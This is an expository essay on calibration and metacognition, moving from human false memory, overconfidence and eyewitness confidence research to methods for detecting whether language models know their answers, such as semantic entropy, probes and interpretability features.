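Distinctive detail helps people tell true memories from constructed ones because they can notice when it is missing. Israel and Schacter (1997), in *Pictorial encoding reduces false recognition of semantic associates*, showed people a picture with each word on a list. They falsely recognised fewer related words that had not been on the list than people who had only seen the words in print. Someone who remembers pictures of a bed and a blanket would expect to remember one for "sleep" too, and so has a reason to reject the word if no picture comes to mind.

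Asking people where a memory came from can help too. In *The eyewitness suggestibility effect and memory for source* (1989), Lindsay and Johnson showed people a picture of an office and then gave them a text that mentioned objects not in the picture. When people were asked only whether they had seen an object, they often said they had seen the ones from the text. This effect disappeared when they were asked whether each object came from the picture, the text, both or neither.

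The same instruction doesn't work for every kind of false memory. Hicks and Marsh (2001) reported the opposite result for word lists in *False recognition occurs more frequently during source identification than during old–new recognition*. In the office experiment, the objects had a real source that people could remember when prompted. The missing word in a list experiment was never presented, so it has no outside source, and asking which speaker said it may encourage people to choose one. General warnings also have limited value, since people still accept missing words after being told to avoid them.

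Questioning people early can record where their memories came from before they forget, but an early error can become part of the memory. In Roediger and McDermott's second experiment, students who had already recalled a list later claimed to remember hearing more of the real words than students who had not, but also more of the missing ones. A student who wrote "sleep" may later mistake the memory of writing it for a memory of hearing it. Neisser and Harsch's early questionnaire was useful mainly as a written record. It did not protect the students' memories, and only a quarter of them remembered filling it in.

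False memories can outlast true ones. McDermott (1996), in *The Persistence of False Memories in List Recall*, found that after two days people recalled related words missing from the lists more often than the words they had heard. People probably remember a list's theme longer than its individual words, and the missing word fits that theme best.

Repetition can reduce or increase false memories, depending on what people repeat. McDermott found that hearing and recalling the same list several times reduced but didn't eliminate false recall. Each hearing gave people another chance to notice that "sleep" was missing. Repeated imagining, as in Goff and Roediger's experiment, doesn't give them that chance.

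Strong expectations cause memory errors because they supply answers that seem too obvious to question. In *Role of schemata in memory for places* (1981), Brewer and Treyens had people wait briefly in an academic's office, then took them to another room and asked what they had seen. Nine of the 30 people who wrote down what they remembered listed books, but the researchers had removed all the books from the office.

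## How closely people's confidence follows their accuracy

Roediger and McDermott's students were confident they had heard words that were not on the lists, but the lists were designed to mislead them. Researchers who have tested calibration more broadly have mostly found that people are too confident, but they disagree about how much of this comes from people's judgement and how much from the choice of questions.

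### Certain and wrong

In 1977 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and had them estimate how likely each answer was to be right. When people said they were 100% certain, they were right only about 70% to 85% of the time. They remained overconfident when they gave odds instead of probabilities. They were also willing to bet money on their judgements, which is evidence that their confidence was sincere, since someone with a hidden doubt would probably have refused.

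In their review *Calibration of Probabilities*, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) found that people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on very easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. In 16 experiments with two-choice questions, average accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People were less confident on harder tests, but their confidence fell by less than half as much as their accuracy. Confidence was unrelated to accuracy on two nearly impossible tasks: deciding whether a European or an Asian child had drawn a picture, and predicting whether a stock would rise or fall.

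Knowing a subject well did not improve people's calibration beyond making the questions easier. Psychology graduate students got 76% of questions right in both psychology and general knowledge, and were no better calibrated on psychology. In a 1962 experiment by Stuart Oskamp, people judged from personality tests whether hospital patients had psychiatric or purely medical problems. Undergraduates, trainees and experienced clinical psychologists were all overconfident overall but underconfident on the easy cases.

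People did even worse when they had to give a range for a figure, such as the population of a country. If they are 98% sure that each range contains the true figure, only 2% of the true figures should fall outside their ranges. In the experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, 20% to 50% did.

Children may be especially overconfident about answers they have to construct. In *How sure am I?*, Zagato, Pizzigallo and colleagues (2026) gave 407 Italian pupils reading tests with factual questions, whose answers were in the text, and inferential questions, whose answers pupils had to work out. Primary school pupils overestimated how well they had done on the inferential questions. They also scored lower on these than secondary school pupils did, so their overconfidence may be another case of the hard–easy effect.

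### Questions chosen to mislead

Rome is farther north than New York, but almost everyone gets this wrong when asked. Quiz writers like such questions and would be unlikely to ask whether Berlin or Rome is farther north. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argued that much of the overconfidence in earlier experiments came from choosing questions this way.

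In their theory, a person first tries to answer from memory, sometimes with a simple step of logic. If that fails, they infer the answer from a cue and are as confident as the cue has been reliable. For example, in West Germany in 1988–89, when only one of two large cities had a football team in the top league, that city was the larger one in 91% of cases. Someone who had learned this and relied on it would be 91% confident and right 91% of the time, as long as the questions were a fair sample of city pairs. If a quiz contained mostly exceptions, the same person would be badly overconfident.

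Gigerenzer and colleagues tested this with 80 students in Germany. The students answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study and 300 questions about which of two West German cities was larger. The 300 questions covered every possible pair of 25 randomly drawn cities.

| | General-knowledge questions | Random pairs of cities |
|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 52.9% | 71.7% |
| Average confidence | 66.7% | 70.8% |
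| Overconfidence | 13.8 points | −0.9 points |
| Right when 100% confident | 72.4% | 90.8% |

The city questions were also easier, which could explain the result without fair sampling. The researchers therefore picked out city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones, and overconfidence returned, so the subject matter was not responsible. But they had picked questions that many students got wrong, which would create overconfidence even in people with no bias. The test therefore doesn't show how people would do on a fair sample that happened to be hard.

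In 1992, Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky tested people on randomly chosen pairs of American states. People picked the state with the higher high-school graduation rate only about half the time, but their average confidence was about 66%. Gigerenzer's theory is consistent with this result, because it predicts good calibration only where people have had a chance to learn which cues are reliable, and few people have compared states' graduation rates.

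The psychologist Peter Juslin independently developed a similar argument. In 2000 he and two colleagues reviewed the experiments with two-choice questions and found average overconfidence of about 9 percentage points for questions that researchers had selected, but only about 1 point for representative samples of questions. The choice of questions therefore seems to explain most of the average overconfidence on this kind of test.

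Gigerenzer and colleagues warned half of the German students that people usually overestimate their knowledge, and they offered half of them a prize for the best performance. The warning made no difference. The prize made students who had not been warned more confident but no more accurate. On the trace-access view, incentives should have helped people report doubts they already had, but this was a weak test because the instructions didn't explain what counted as the best performance. Changing how researchers ask for confidence has also done little. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983), in *Categorical Confidence*, tried a procedure that relied less on numbers and had people compare how well they knew the answers to different questions, and the results were about the same as before.

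People do better at estimating their total score. After each block of 50 questions, the German students guessed how many they had got right. On the general-knowledge questions, their guesses were on average only 1.2 too low, whereas their confidence in individual answers implied a total about seven too high. Many students still guessed wrong, but their errors partly cancelled out in the average because 44 guessed too low and 35 too high. On the city questions they guessed about nine too low, probably because they expected a quiz to contain trick questions.

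### Random error in judgements

In 1994 Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed that random error alone can make people look overconfident. Suppose a woman answers 100 questions. She has a 60% chance of being right on each of the 50 harder ones and a 90% chance on each of the 50 easier ones. She misjudges the difficulty of one question in five at random, so she gives 90% confidence to ten of the harder questions and 60% to ten of the easier ones.

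Of the 50 answers she gives with 90% confidence, she can expect to get 40 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.6 = 42 right, or 84%. Of the 50 she gives with 60% confidence, she can expect to get 40 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.9 = 33 right, or 66%. She therefore appears overconfident when she is sure and underconfident when she is unsure. If a researcher sorts the questions by difficulty instead, her average confidence is 66% on the harder ones, where she gets 60% right, and 84% on the easier ones, where she gets 90% right. This is the hard–easy effect, and it appears even though she overestimates and underestimates her chances equally often and her average confidence, 75%, equals her average accuracy.

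Errors of this kind can't explain why average confidence is too high, unless the scale biases them in one direction. On a scale from 50% to 100%, someone who is guessing should answer 50%, so any error makes their confidence too high. When Juslin and his colleagues corrected for these scale effects and for the mathematical link between difficulty and overconfidence, the hard–easy effect almost disappeared.

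These objections don't explain all overconfidence. The German students were wrong on 9% of the city questions they were completely certain about. Random error may have raised their confidence in a few doubtful answers to 100%, but Gigerenzer and colleagues also suggest that people are certain mainly when they believe they remember the answer, and that what they remember is sometimes wrong. These errors would come from apparent retrieval rather than from guessing based on cues. The overconfidence is clearer when people give ranges. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found in 2004 that random error in setting the two ends of a range explains part of it, but that people's ranges are also systematically too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should be.

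### Forecasters and feedback

Weather forecasters are the best-known example of good calibration. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, reported the outcomes of 1,951 of his predictions. Of those he had marked "almost certain", 98.5% came true, compared with 93.8% of those he gave a normal probability and 78.7% of those he marked doubtful.

Early American forecasters were less accurate. In Salt Lake City in 1951, eight of them gave probabilities of rain that were too high over most of the scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that they were hedging, since people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one. By 1967–68 the United States Weather Bureau's forecasts were off by an average of only 3 percentage points for the period immediately ahead and 5 for a later period. The meteorologist Allan Murphy attributed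 the improvement partly to forecasters' growing experience with probabilities.

Weather forecasters, unlike clinicians or quiz players, get an undisputed result the next day and then face a very similar question again. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on 50 days and sees rain on only 30 of them can tell that 70% was too high. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, notes that expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers, who also get regular feedback, show little or no overconfidence.

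Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) also gave a mathematical reason to expect feedback to help. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, they showed that people who know how all their previous predictions turned out should always expect to be calibrated. Without that knowledge, people should expect this only if they regard the events as independent of each other. For example, a student who has learned geography from an outdated atlas will make many related mistakes and can't discover them by thinking alone. Once some of the answers are marked wrong, the student has a reason to be less sure of the rest.

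Reliable feedback on calibration requires many answers. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a person who says 20% when the right figure is 35%, and 80% when it is 70%. On a test of 100 questions, this person could have as much as a 50% chance of appearing perfectly calibrated.

People can sometimes be well calibrated without feedback. In a 1975 study by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, 150 Israeli students with no training estimated the probability of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and Russia, such as a meeting with Mao. Their estimates were close to the actual frequencies, but there were only 15 events, so a few surprises could have changed the result considerably.

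People who forecast world politics get slower and less regular feedback than weather forecasters, but they can improve too. Barbara Mellers and her colleagues ran one of the teams in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence agency sponsored from 2011. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections and treaties, and the researchers rated their forecasts with the Brier score. They randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course in probability, which taught them, for instance, to start from how often similar events had happened. They reported in 2014 that training improved both calibration and discrimination, as did working in teams. Over four years, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained ones. Both groups had volunteered to make forecasts for months, so other people might gain more or less from the course.

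### Confident eyewitnesses

Courts have to decide how much weight to give a confident witness. Many psychologists used to advise them that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. In 2017 John Wixted and Gary Wells argued that this was wrong for the first time a witness identifies someone, provided that the police follow five rules:

- The line-up includes only one suspect, alongside people the police know to be innocent.
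- The suspect does not stand out from the others.
- The officer warns the witness that the culprit may not be there.
- The officer running the line-up does not know which person is the suspect.
- The officer records the witness's confidence immediately.

In laboratory experiments that met these conditions, witnesses who picked out the suspect with high confidence were correct about 97% of the time on average. Witnesses with low confidence were much less accurate. According to Gustafsson and colleagues, the prevailing view among researchers is that confidence and accuracy are consistently but imperfectly related.

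A witness's confidence at a trial months later can be a poor guide to accuracy. The law professor Brandon Garrett studied the trials of people who were convicted after mistaken identifications and later cleared by DNA tests. In 57% of 161 cases, the trial record showed that a witness had not been certain at first.

Confidence can grow without any new evidence. In a 1998 experiment by Wells and Amy Bradfield, people watched a video of a man and then picked someone from a set of photographs that did not include him. Some were then told that they had identified the suspect. They later remembered being more certain at the time of their choice than people who were told nothing did. This kind of feedback harms calibration because it tells witnesses whom the police suspect but not whether they chose correctly, whereas weather forecasters find out whether it rained. In a second line-up, the suspect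 may look familiar from the first, and the witness can mistake that familiarity for a memory of the crime.

Critics, including Shari Berkowitz, Elizabeth Loftus and Garrett, object that the police often don't follow the five rules, so jurors may give a witness's confidence too much weight. They also argue that witnesses sometimes make confident mistakes even under good conditions. Other researchers have found that a poor view of the culprit can make even confident identifications less accurate.

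The 97% figure also depends on how often the suspect is guilty, which experimenters can choose. Suppose witnesses confidently identify the suspect in 40% of line-ups with a guilty suspect and 1% of those with an innocent one. If half of 1,000 suspects are guilty, witnesses make 200 correct and 5 mistaken confident identifications, so about 98% are correct. If only 100 of the suspects are guilty, they make 40 correct and 9 mistaken ones, and the figure falls to 82%, even though the witnesses are equally good. Police who put people in line-ups on little evidence would make confident identifications less reliable.

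The two sides agree about later confidence. In 2021 Wixted and Wells joined Loftus and Garrett in recommending that police test a witness's memory of a suspect only once.

### Separating self-knowledge from skill

People who find a task easier also tend to look better at judging their own answers. Suppose Anna and Ben each see faint stripes and have to say whether they tilt left or right. Psychologists measure how well they tell the two apart with d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

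d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of left-tilting stripes that a person calls left, F is the share of right-tilting stripes that the person calls left, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Anna calls 84% of the left-tilting stripes left and 16% of the right-tilting ones, which gives a d′ of 2. Ben's shares are 69% and 31%, so his d′ is 1.

Now suppose that both base their confidence on all the evidence behind their choices, and that this evidence follows normal distributions. Anna's AUROC will then be about 0.80 and Ben's about 0.66, although neither could do any better with the evidence they have. Ben's is lower because his wrong answers resemble his right ones more closely. A researcher who compared only these figures, or the raw correlation between confidence and accuracy, would wrongly conclude that Anna knows herself better.

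Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a correction in 2012. They first ask what d′ a person would need in order to produce the observed confidence ratings, if that person's confidence used all the evidence behind each choice. This value is meta-d′. Dividing it by the person's real d′ gives a measure of metacognitive efficiency, often called the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

In the example, both Anna and Ben have an M-ratio of 1. If Anna's AUROC fell to 0.66 while her choices stayed as good, her meta-d′ would be about 1 and her M-ratio 0.5. Her d′ would still be 2, but her confidence would be only as informative as if her d′ were 1. The ratio can also exceed 1, for instance when someone notices a mistake just after answering.

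The correction matters when researchers compare groups with different abilities. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* (Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on healthy older adults, who usually remember events less well than younger people do. If older adults can hardly tell which names and faces they saw together, their confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones, however good their self-monitoring is. A raw measure would make their self-knowledge look worse than it is. Even so, most early studies found that older adults were as good as younger ones at predicting which newly learned items they would remember.

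Most research on ageing has used the gamma correlation rather than meta-d′, so differences in memory may have distorted some comparisons. However, Pournaghdali and colleagues cite evidence that the M-ratio can vary with a person's general level of confidence, which it is meant to leave out.

### Training people to judge their answers

People can learn to be better calibrated on a task they practise. In a 1958 experiment, 14 people judged whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and saw their own calibration results after each of five sessions. The average gap between their confidence and their accuracy shrank by 48%. The gap grew by 36% in six people who did not see their calibration results.

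Such gains may reflect a simple adjustment in confidence. Oskamp trained some of his undergraduates to be better calibrated, and their average confidence fell from 78% to 74% while their accuracy stayed at 68%. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people feedback in 11 sessions, but nearly all the improvement came immediately after the first. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. About a third of the participants were well calibrated on some tasks before training.

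A person who has learned only to lower their confidence should be better calibrated on other hard tasks and worse calibrated on easy ones. Training has transferred unevenly. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. In a 1961 experiment, eight people received feedback on judging coloured dots, general statements and weights, and were then better calibrated on word pairs than eight people who had received none. In their review, Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that people might need separate training on hard and easy questions before the benefits would carry over.

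Jason Carpenter and his colleagues reported a more promising result in 2019. Over eight sessions of difficult visual judgements, 29 people received feedback on their confidence, and 32 others received feedback only on whether their choices were right. The first group's confidence ratings became more accurate, as measured by the Brier score, and the improvement carried over to new images and to a memory test. Their M-ratio also rose, so they seemed to have learned more than how confident to be overall.

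Martin Rouy and his colleagues questioned this in 2022. They pointed out that the first session in Carpenter's experiment had offered no reward for good confidence judgements, so people may have tried harder later without becoming more capable. The instructions for the confidence scale also didn't match how the researchers rewarded people's ratings, so people may have needed time to work out which ratings earned the most. When they repeated the training with both problems corrected, Rouy and his colleagues found moderate evidence that it had no effect.

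Nadia Haddara and Dobromir Rahnev tested feedback on a larger scale, with 518 people in two experiments. About half learned after every visual judgement whether they had been right. Even after seven days of practice, the feedback did not make them better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, although it did improve their calibration. If this holds for other kinds of question, feedback can teach people how often they are wrong much more easily than it can teach them which answers to doubt.

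## Whether language models carry a signal of what they know

A language model's confidence can also match its accuracy on average without showing which answers to doubt. Saynova and colleagues could tell recall from guesswork by measuring activity inside small models, but a user needs a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers have looked for one in the probabilities of a model's tokens, the agreement among its repeated answers and its internal activity. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), it is still unclear to what extent language models have metacognition. However, a model could carry a useful signal without using it.

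### The probability of an answer

The simplest signal is the probability that the model gave to its own answer. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, but this penalises long answers. A three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.65, while a twelve-token answer with 0.9 for every token has only 0.28. Researchers therefore often average the logarithms instead:

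score = (1/n) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | question and earlier tokens)

The twelve-token answer then scores slightly higher, because its tokens were more probable on average.

Averaging doesn't solve the problem that one answer can be worded in many ways. A model asked for the capital of France may divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". Each wording then gets a low probability, even if the model would never name another city. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the options are fixed, which may be one reason Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on them.

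Kadavath and colleagues also found that training a model to be an assistant can make its probabilities too extreme, and Yona and colleagues cite several later studies with similar results.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with differences in wording by grouping answers by meaning. Their method has four steps:

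1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
2. Have a language model check whether each answer implies the others. Two answers that imply each other go into the same group.
3. Work out the share p of the answers in each group.
4. Calculate the entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose a model answers ten times where Astrid Lindgren was born. Nine answers name Vimmerby, in various wordings, and one names Stockholm. The semantic entropy is

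H = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33

Now suppose that the question is about a less famous writer, and the model names Gothenburg four times, Malmö three times and Uppsala three times:

H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 1.09

The score would range from zero, if all ten answers had the same meaning, to 2.30, if all ten had different meanings. If the model never repeated a wording, a method that compared exact wordings would give 2.30 for both writers and miss the difference between them. Each question gets only one score, so a user who received "Vimmerby" would see the same reassuring 0.33 as one who received "Stockholm".

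This example uses the simple version of the method, which only counts answers and so works on models whose probabilities are unavailable. The standard version gives more weight to answers to which the model assigns a higher probability, and it performs about equally well.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the standard version on six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion weights. The questions covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and mathematical word problems. These are the average results:

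| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with solved examples | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on internal activity | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy did about equally well in all three model families and at every size. P(True) improved with size, so it might compare better with semantic entropy in today's much larger models.

The grouping step also makes mistakes. Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998" when asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The method put these answers into different groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer. In a blog post about the method, the Oxford research group OATML (2024) describes the opposite error, in which the method treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent in answers to a question about encephalitis. The group estimates that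 the method takes roughly ten times as much computing as answering the question alone.

The method can also assess a long answer claim by claim. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but little else about them online. A program split the biographies into 150 claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and put those questions to GPT-4. Disagreement among the answers predicted false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Scoring each claim could therefore help separate facts the model has stored from details it has invented.

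### Probes of internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. If x is the list of activations at one layer, a linear probe calculates

P(known) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Training adjusts only w and b, and leaves the model's own weights alone.

In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) trained probes to predict, before a model answered, whether it could recall a detail such as the director of a film. On facts not used to train the probes, the AUROC was about 0.90 for two Gemma 2 models and between 0.84 and 0.86 for three Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters. It was only 0.55 for the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters. The signal was absent from the untrained Pythia network and appeared early in training.

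These figures can't be compared directly with those for semantic entropy, because Tamoyan and colleagues labelled facts by where the tokens of the correct answer ranked in the model's predictions, not by whether the model answered correctly. A fact counted as known if more of these tokens were among the 500 most likely than among the least likely 30% of the vocabulary, and as forgotten if the reverse was true. A model could therefore be counted as knowing a director's name that it ranked 400th, even though it would have answered with a different name. Facts whose tokens all ranked between these limits got no label, which removed many of the difficult cases.

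Tamoyan and colleagues also tested whether the probe for the smaller Gemma model still worked when they changed the text around the fact.

| Change to the text | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.896 |
| Single quotation marks around the name | 0.882 |
| An unrelated sentence first | 0.871 |
| The same fact as a question first | 0.856 |
| Facts about other subjects first | 0.845 |
| Facts about the same subject first | 0.771 |

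The last result matters most in practice, because people often ask several questions about the same subject in one conversation.

Probes can do worse on questions that differ from those they were trained on. This happened with the classifier that Farquhar and colleagues trained, and Yona and colleagues cite several other studies in which probes for truth generalised poorly. A probe learns any pattern that separates its training examples. If a model's mistakes about films are mostly about foreign ones, a probe can succeed by detecting foreign titles, and will be useless for questions about chemistry. Tamoyan and colleagues had to discard some of their sentence templates because the phrasing created misleading patterns. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training examples.

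*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* (ICML 2026) looked for a more general signal in a larger model and identified patterns of activity that track the uncertainty in the model's answer probabilities on factual questions. It argues that the model's confidence-related behaviour draws on reusable signals like these rather than on separate rules of thumb for each task.

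### Familiar names

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change the model's internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this with Gemma 2 in *Do I Know This Entity?*.

They first asked the models for details about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A subject counted as known if the model got at least two details right and as unknown if it got every detail wrong. They left out the subjects in between.

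They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large collection:

x ≈ Σ aⱼdⱼ + b

Each dⱼ is a fixed pattern of activity, and aⱼ is how strongly that pattern is present. For most features, aⱼ is zero. In the middle layers, Ferrando and colleagues found some features that were active almost only for known subjects and others almost only for unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated a known-name feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-name feature. The same two features distinguished the film *12 Angry Men* from the invented *20 Angry Men*, and also worked for cities and songs.

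Next, they added one of these patterns to the activations while a model was answering:

new x = x + αd

Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, when it had previously declined only some of them. The same change also made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss.

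The added patterns were about twice as large as the model's normal activity, so these experiments show what the features can do when they are unusually strong. A second experiment gives better evidence of their normal role. When the weights were altered so that the model could no longer produce the unknown-name pattern, it declined far fewer questions. Ferrando and colleagues found similar but weaker effects in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

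The features also affected retrieval. Some attention heads carry facts about a subject from its name to the end of the question, where the model produces its answer. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made these heads draw less on the name, even when the model knew the subject. The familiarity signal in Gemma therefore helps control how much the model retrieves, whereas Hart's monitor detects a stored answer separately from the process that retrieves it.

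Ferrando and colleagues found the features in models trained only to predict text. Chat training apparently connected this existing signal to a new behaviour, declining questions.

### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this connection in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model released in 2024. They gave it a name it did not recognise, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays. The model named pickleball when it was continuing a text, but in a chat it apologised and said it could find no record of him.

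The difference came from a group of "can't answer" features, which the chat format activates by default, whatever the question. They push the model towards declining unless a sign of knowledge suppresses them. A familiar name provides that sign by activating known-name features. The model answers "Basketball" for Michael Jordan because his name activates these features, but it declines for Batkin because his name does not.

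Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features. When they activated the known-name features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical".

However, activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the successful changes had to be very strong. The researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. They also say their method gives satisfying results for only about a quarter of the questions they try, and that the published examples are successes.

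### A familiar name and an unknown fact

The default can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. They traced the mistake through these steps:

1. The chat format activated the "can't answer" features, as it does for any question.
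2. Karpathy's name activated several of the known-name and known-answer features, although more weakly than Jordan's.
3. These features suppressed the "can't answer" features, even though the model couldn't name one of his papers.
4. With nothing left to stop it from answering, the model produced a plausible guess, a well-known paper from Karpathy's field.

When the researchers strongly suppressed the known-name features, the "can't answer" features became active again and the model eventually declined. It had declined from the start when they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their group whose name was less familiar to it.

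The mistake resembles the one in Reder and Ritter's experiment, where familiar numbers made people expect to know the answer to a new arithmetic problem. In both cases, a familiar part of the question prompted an attempt to answer without a stored fact to support it. This fits the inferential view better than the trace-access hypothesis. Familiarity is still a reasonable cue, because when a name appears often in a model's training data, facts about the person usually appear there too.

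Models have many opportunities to make such mistakes. In the tests by Tamoyan and colleagues, the smaller Gemma model knew some facts but not others about 1,865 of 3,669 subjects. A signal tied to the name alone can't distinguish the facts the model knows from the ones it doesn't. Ferrando and colleagues counted a subject as known if the model got at least two details right, even if it got others wrong, so their known-name features don't show which details the model knows.

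Researchers searched an earlier Gemma chat model with 2 billion weights for a signal that predicts whether a particular answer will be right. The best feature they found separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. The same feature was active on news reports that the cause of a fire was still under investigation or that police had not disclosed a man's condition. It seems to represent missing information in general, whether a reporter or the model lacks it.

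### How well the signals separate right from wrong

Published results for factual questions are fairly similar across methods and models. Yona and colleagues place most AUROC values between 0.70 and 0.85, a range that includes the average of 0.79 for semantic entropy. They also cite Savage and colleagues (2025), whose best result for GPT-4 on medical questions was 0.79 as well, and Kang and colleagues (2025), who found only 0.68 to 0.72 when GPT-4o-mini wrote biographies.

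At an AUROC of 0.79, a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen right one about one time in five. A model that abstained whenever its confidence was low would therefore withhold many right answers. Good calibration would not prevent this. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with 75% accuracy, and its AUROC was only 0.71.

These figures come from models that are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models know far more, but that does not necessarily improve their AUROC. As a model learns the answers to easier questions, its remaining mistakes may come from harder ones, where it has partial knowledge and a plausible guess. In 2026, Yona and colleagues still knew of no method that achieved an AUROC close to 0.95 on questions that demand a lot of factual knowledge.

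Yona and colleagues suspect that models often lack the information needed to do much better. Other researchers think that models represent whether a claim is true, but that probes are not yet good enough to detect this. Existing probes transfer poorly, which supports Yona and colleagues' view but can't rule out a better probe. To be convincing, a probe would have to work on subjects, question formats and rare facts that were absent from its training.

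### Mistakes repeated every time

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, a narrower use of the word than in psychology. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a wrong one. Repeating the question exposes an error like this, but errors that a model makes consistently are hard to detect.

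Semantic entropy does not expose an error that the model makes every time. If a model learned from its training data that Sydney is the capital of Australia, all ten answers might say so. The entropy would then be zero, the same as for ten correct answers. In a University of Oxford announcement (2024), Farquhar warned that the most dangerous failures occur when a system is confidently and systematically wrong.

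Even a moderate number of consistent errors can keep the AUROC within the published range. Suppose a model gives the same answer every time to 80% of the questions it gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. Suppose also that among the remaining questions, every right answer has lower entropy than every wrong one. The inconsistent wrong answers, 60% of the total, then always rank below the right answers. The consistent wrong answers tie with 80% of the right answers and rank above the rest, so

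AUROC = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0) = 0.76

Better grouping or more samples could not improve this score, because the information is missing from the answers themselves.

A probe might still detect some consistent errors. If a model's training data contained both the mistake about Sydney and many corrections of it, the model's activations for the mistake might differ from those for an undisputed fact. But if the training data contained only the mistake, the activations could look just like those for a true fact. Yona and colleagues cite several studies that found factual errors made with high intrinsic confidence.

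Farquhar and colleagues argue that a large share of the errors made by the models they tested were arbitrary. Their evidence is that semantic entropy, which can detect only arbitrary errors, did better than methods that could also detect other kinds. This evidence is indirect, since the other methods may have been worse at detecting errors of any kind. The share may also have changed since then, because a model that learns to favour its most likely answer will repeat its mistakes more consistently.

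### Complete, partial and outdated memories

Researchers can test these signals more cleanly if they control what a model has learned. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to about 3 billion weights on the diaries of invented people. Each diarist had one to eight entries, and each entry was a separate training document. The researchers then asked the models for all of a diarist's entries in order. During training, the models had seen complete answers of this kind for other diarists but not for those in the test.

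Small models produced a seemingly random number of entries, leaving some out or inventing extra ones. Large enough models trained on enough diarists usually produced the right number, and were as accurate with eight entries as with one. To stop at the right point, a model needs some information about what it has stored, but it need not know the total in advance. It could stop after the third entry because nothing in its weights supports a fourth.

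These diaries were complete and free of contradictions, unlike much of what a model learns. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, also from ICML in 2026, examined what happens when a model's knowledge is less orderly. It compared models that were smaller, had damaged memories, had their reasoning cut short, had less precisely stored weights, or could consult evidence. Some were about equally accurate but differed greatly in calibration and overconfidence. Partial or outdated memories caused much more overconfidence than knowing nothing or answering from supplied evidence did.

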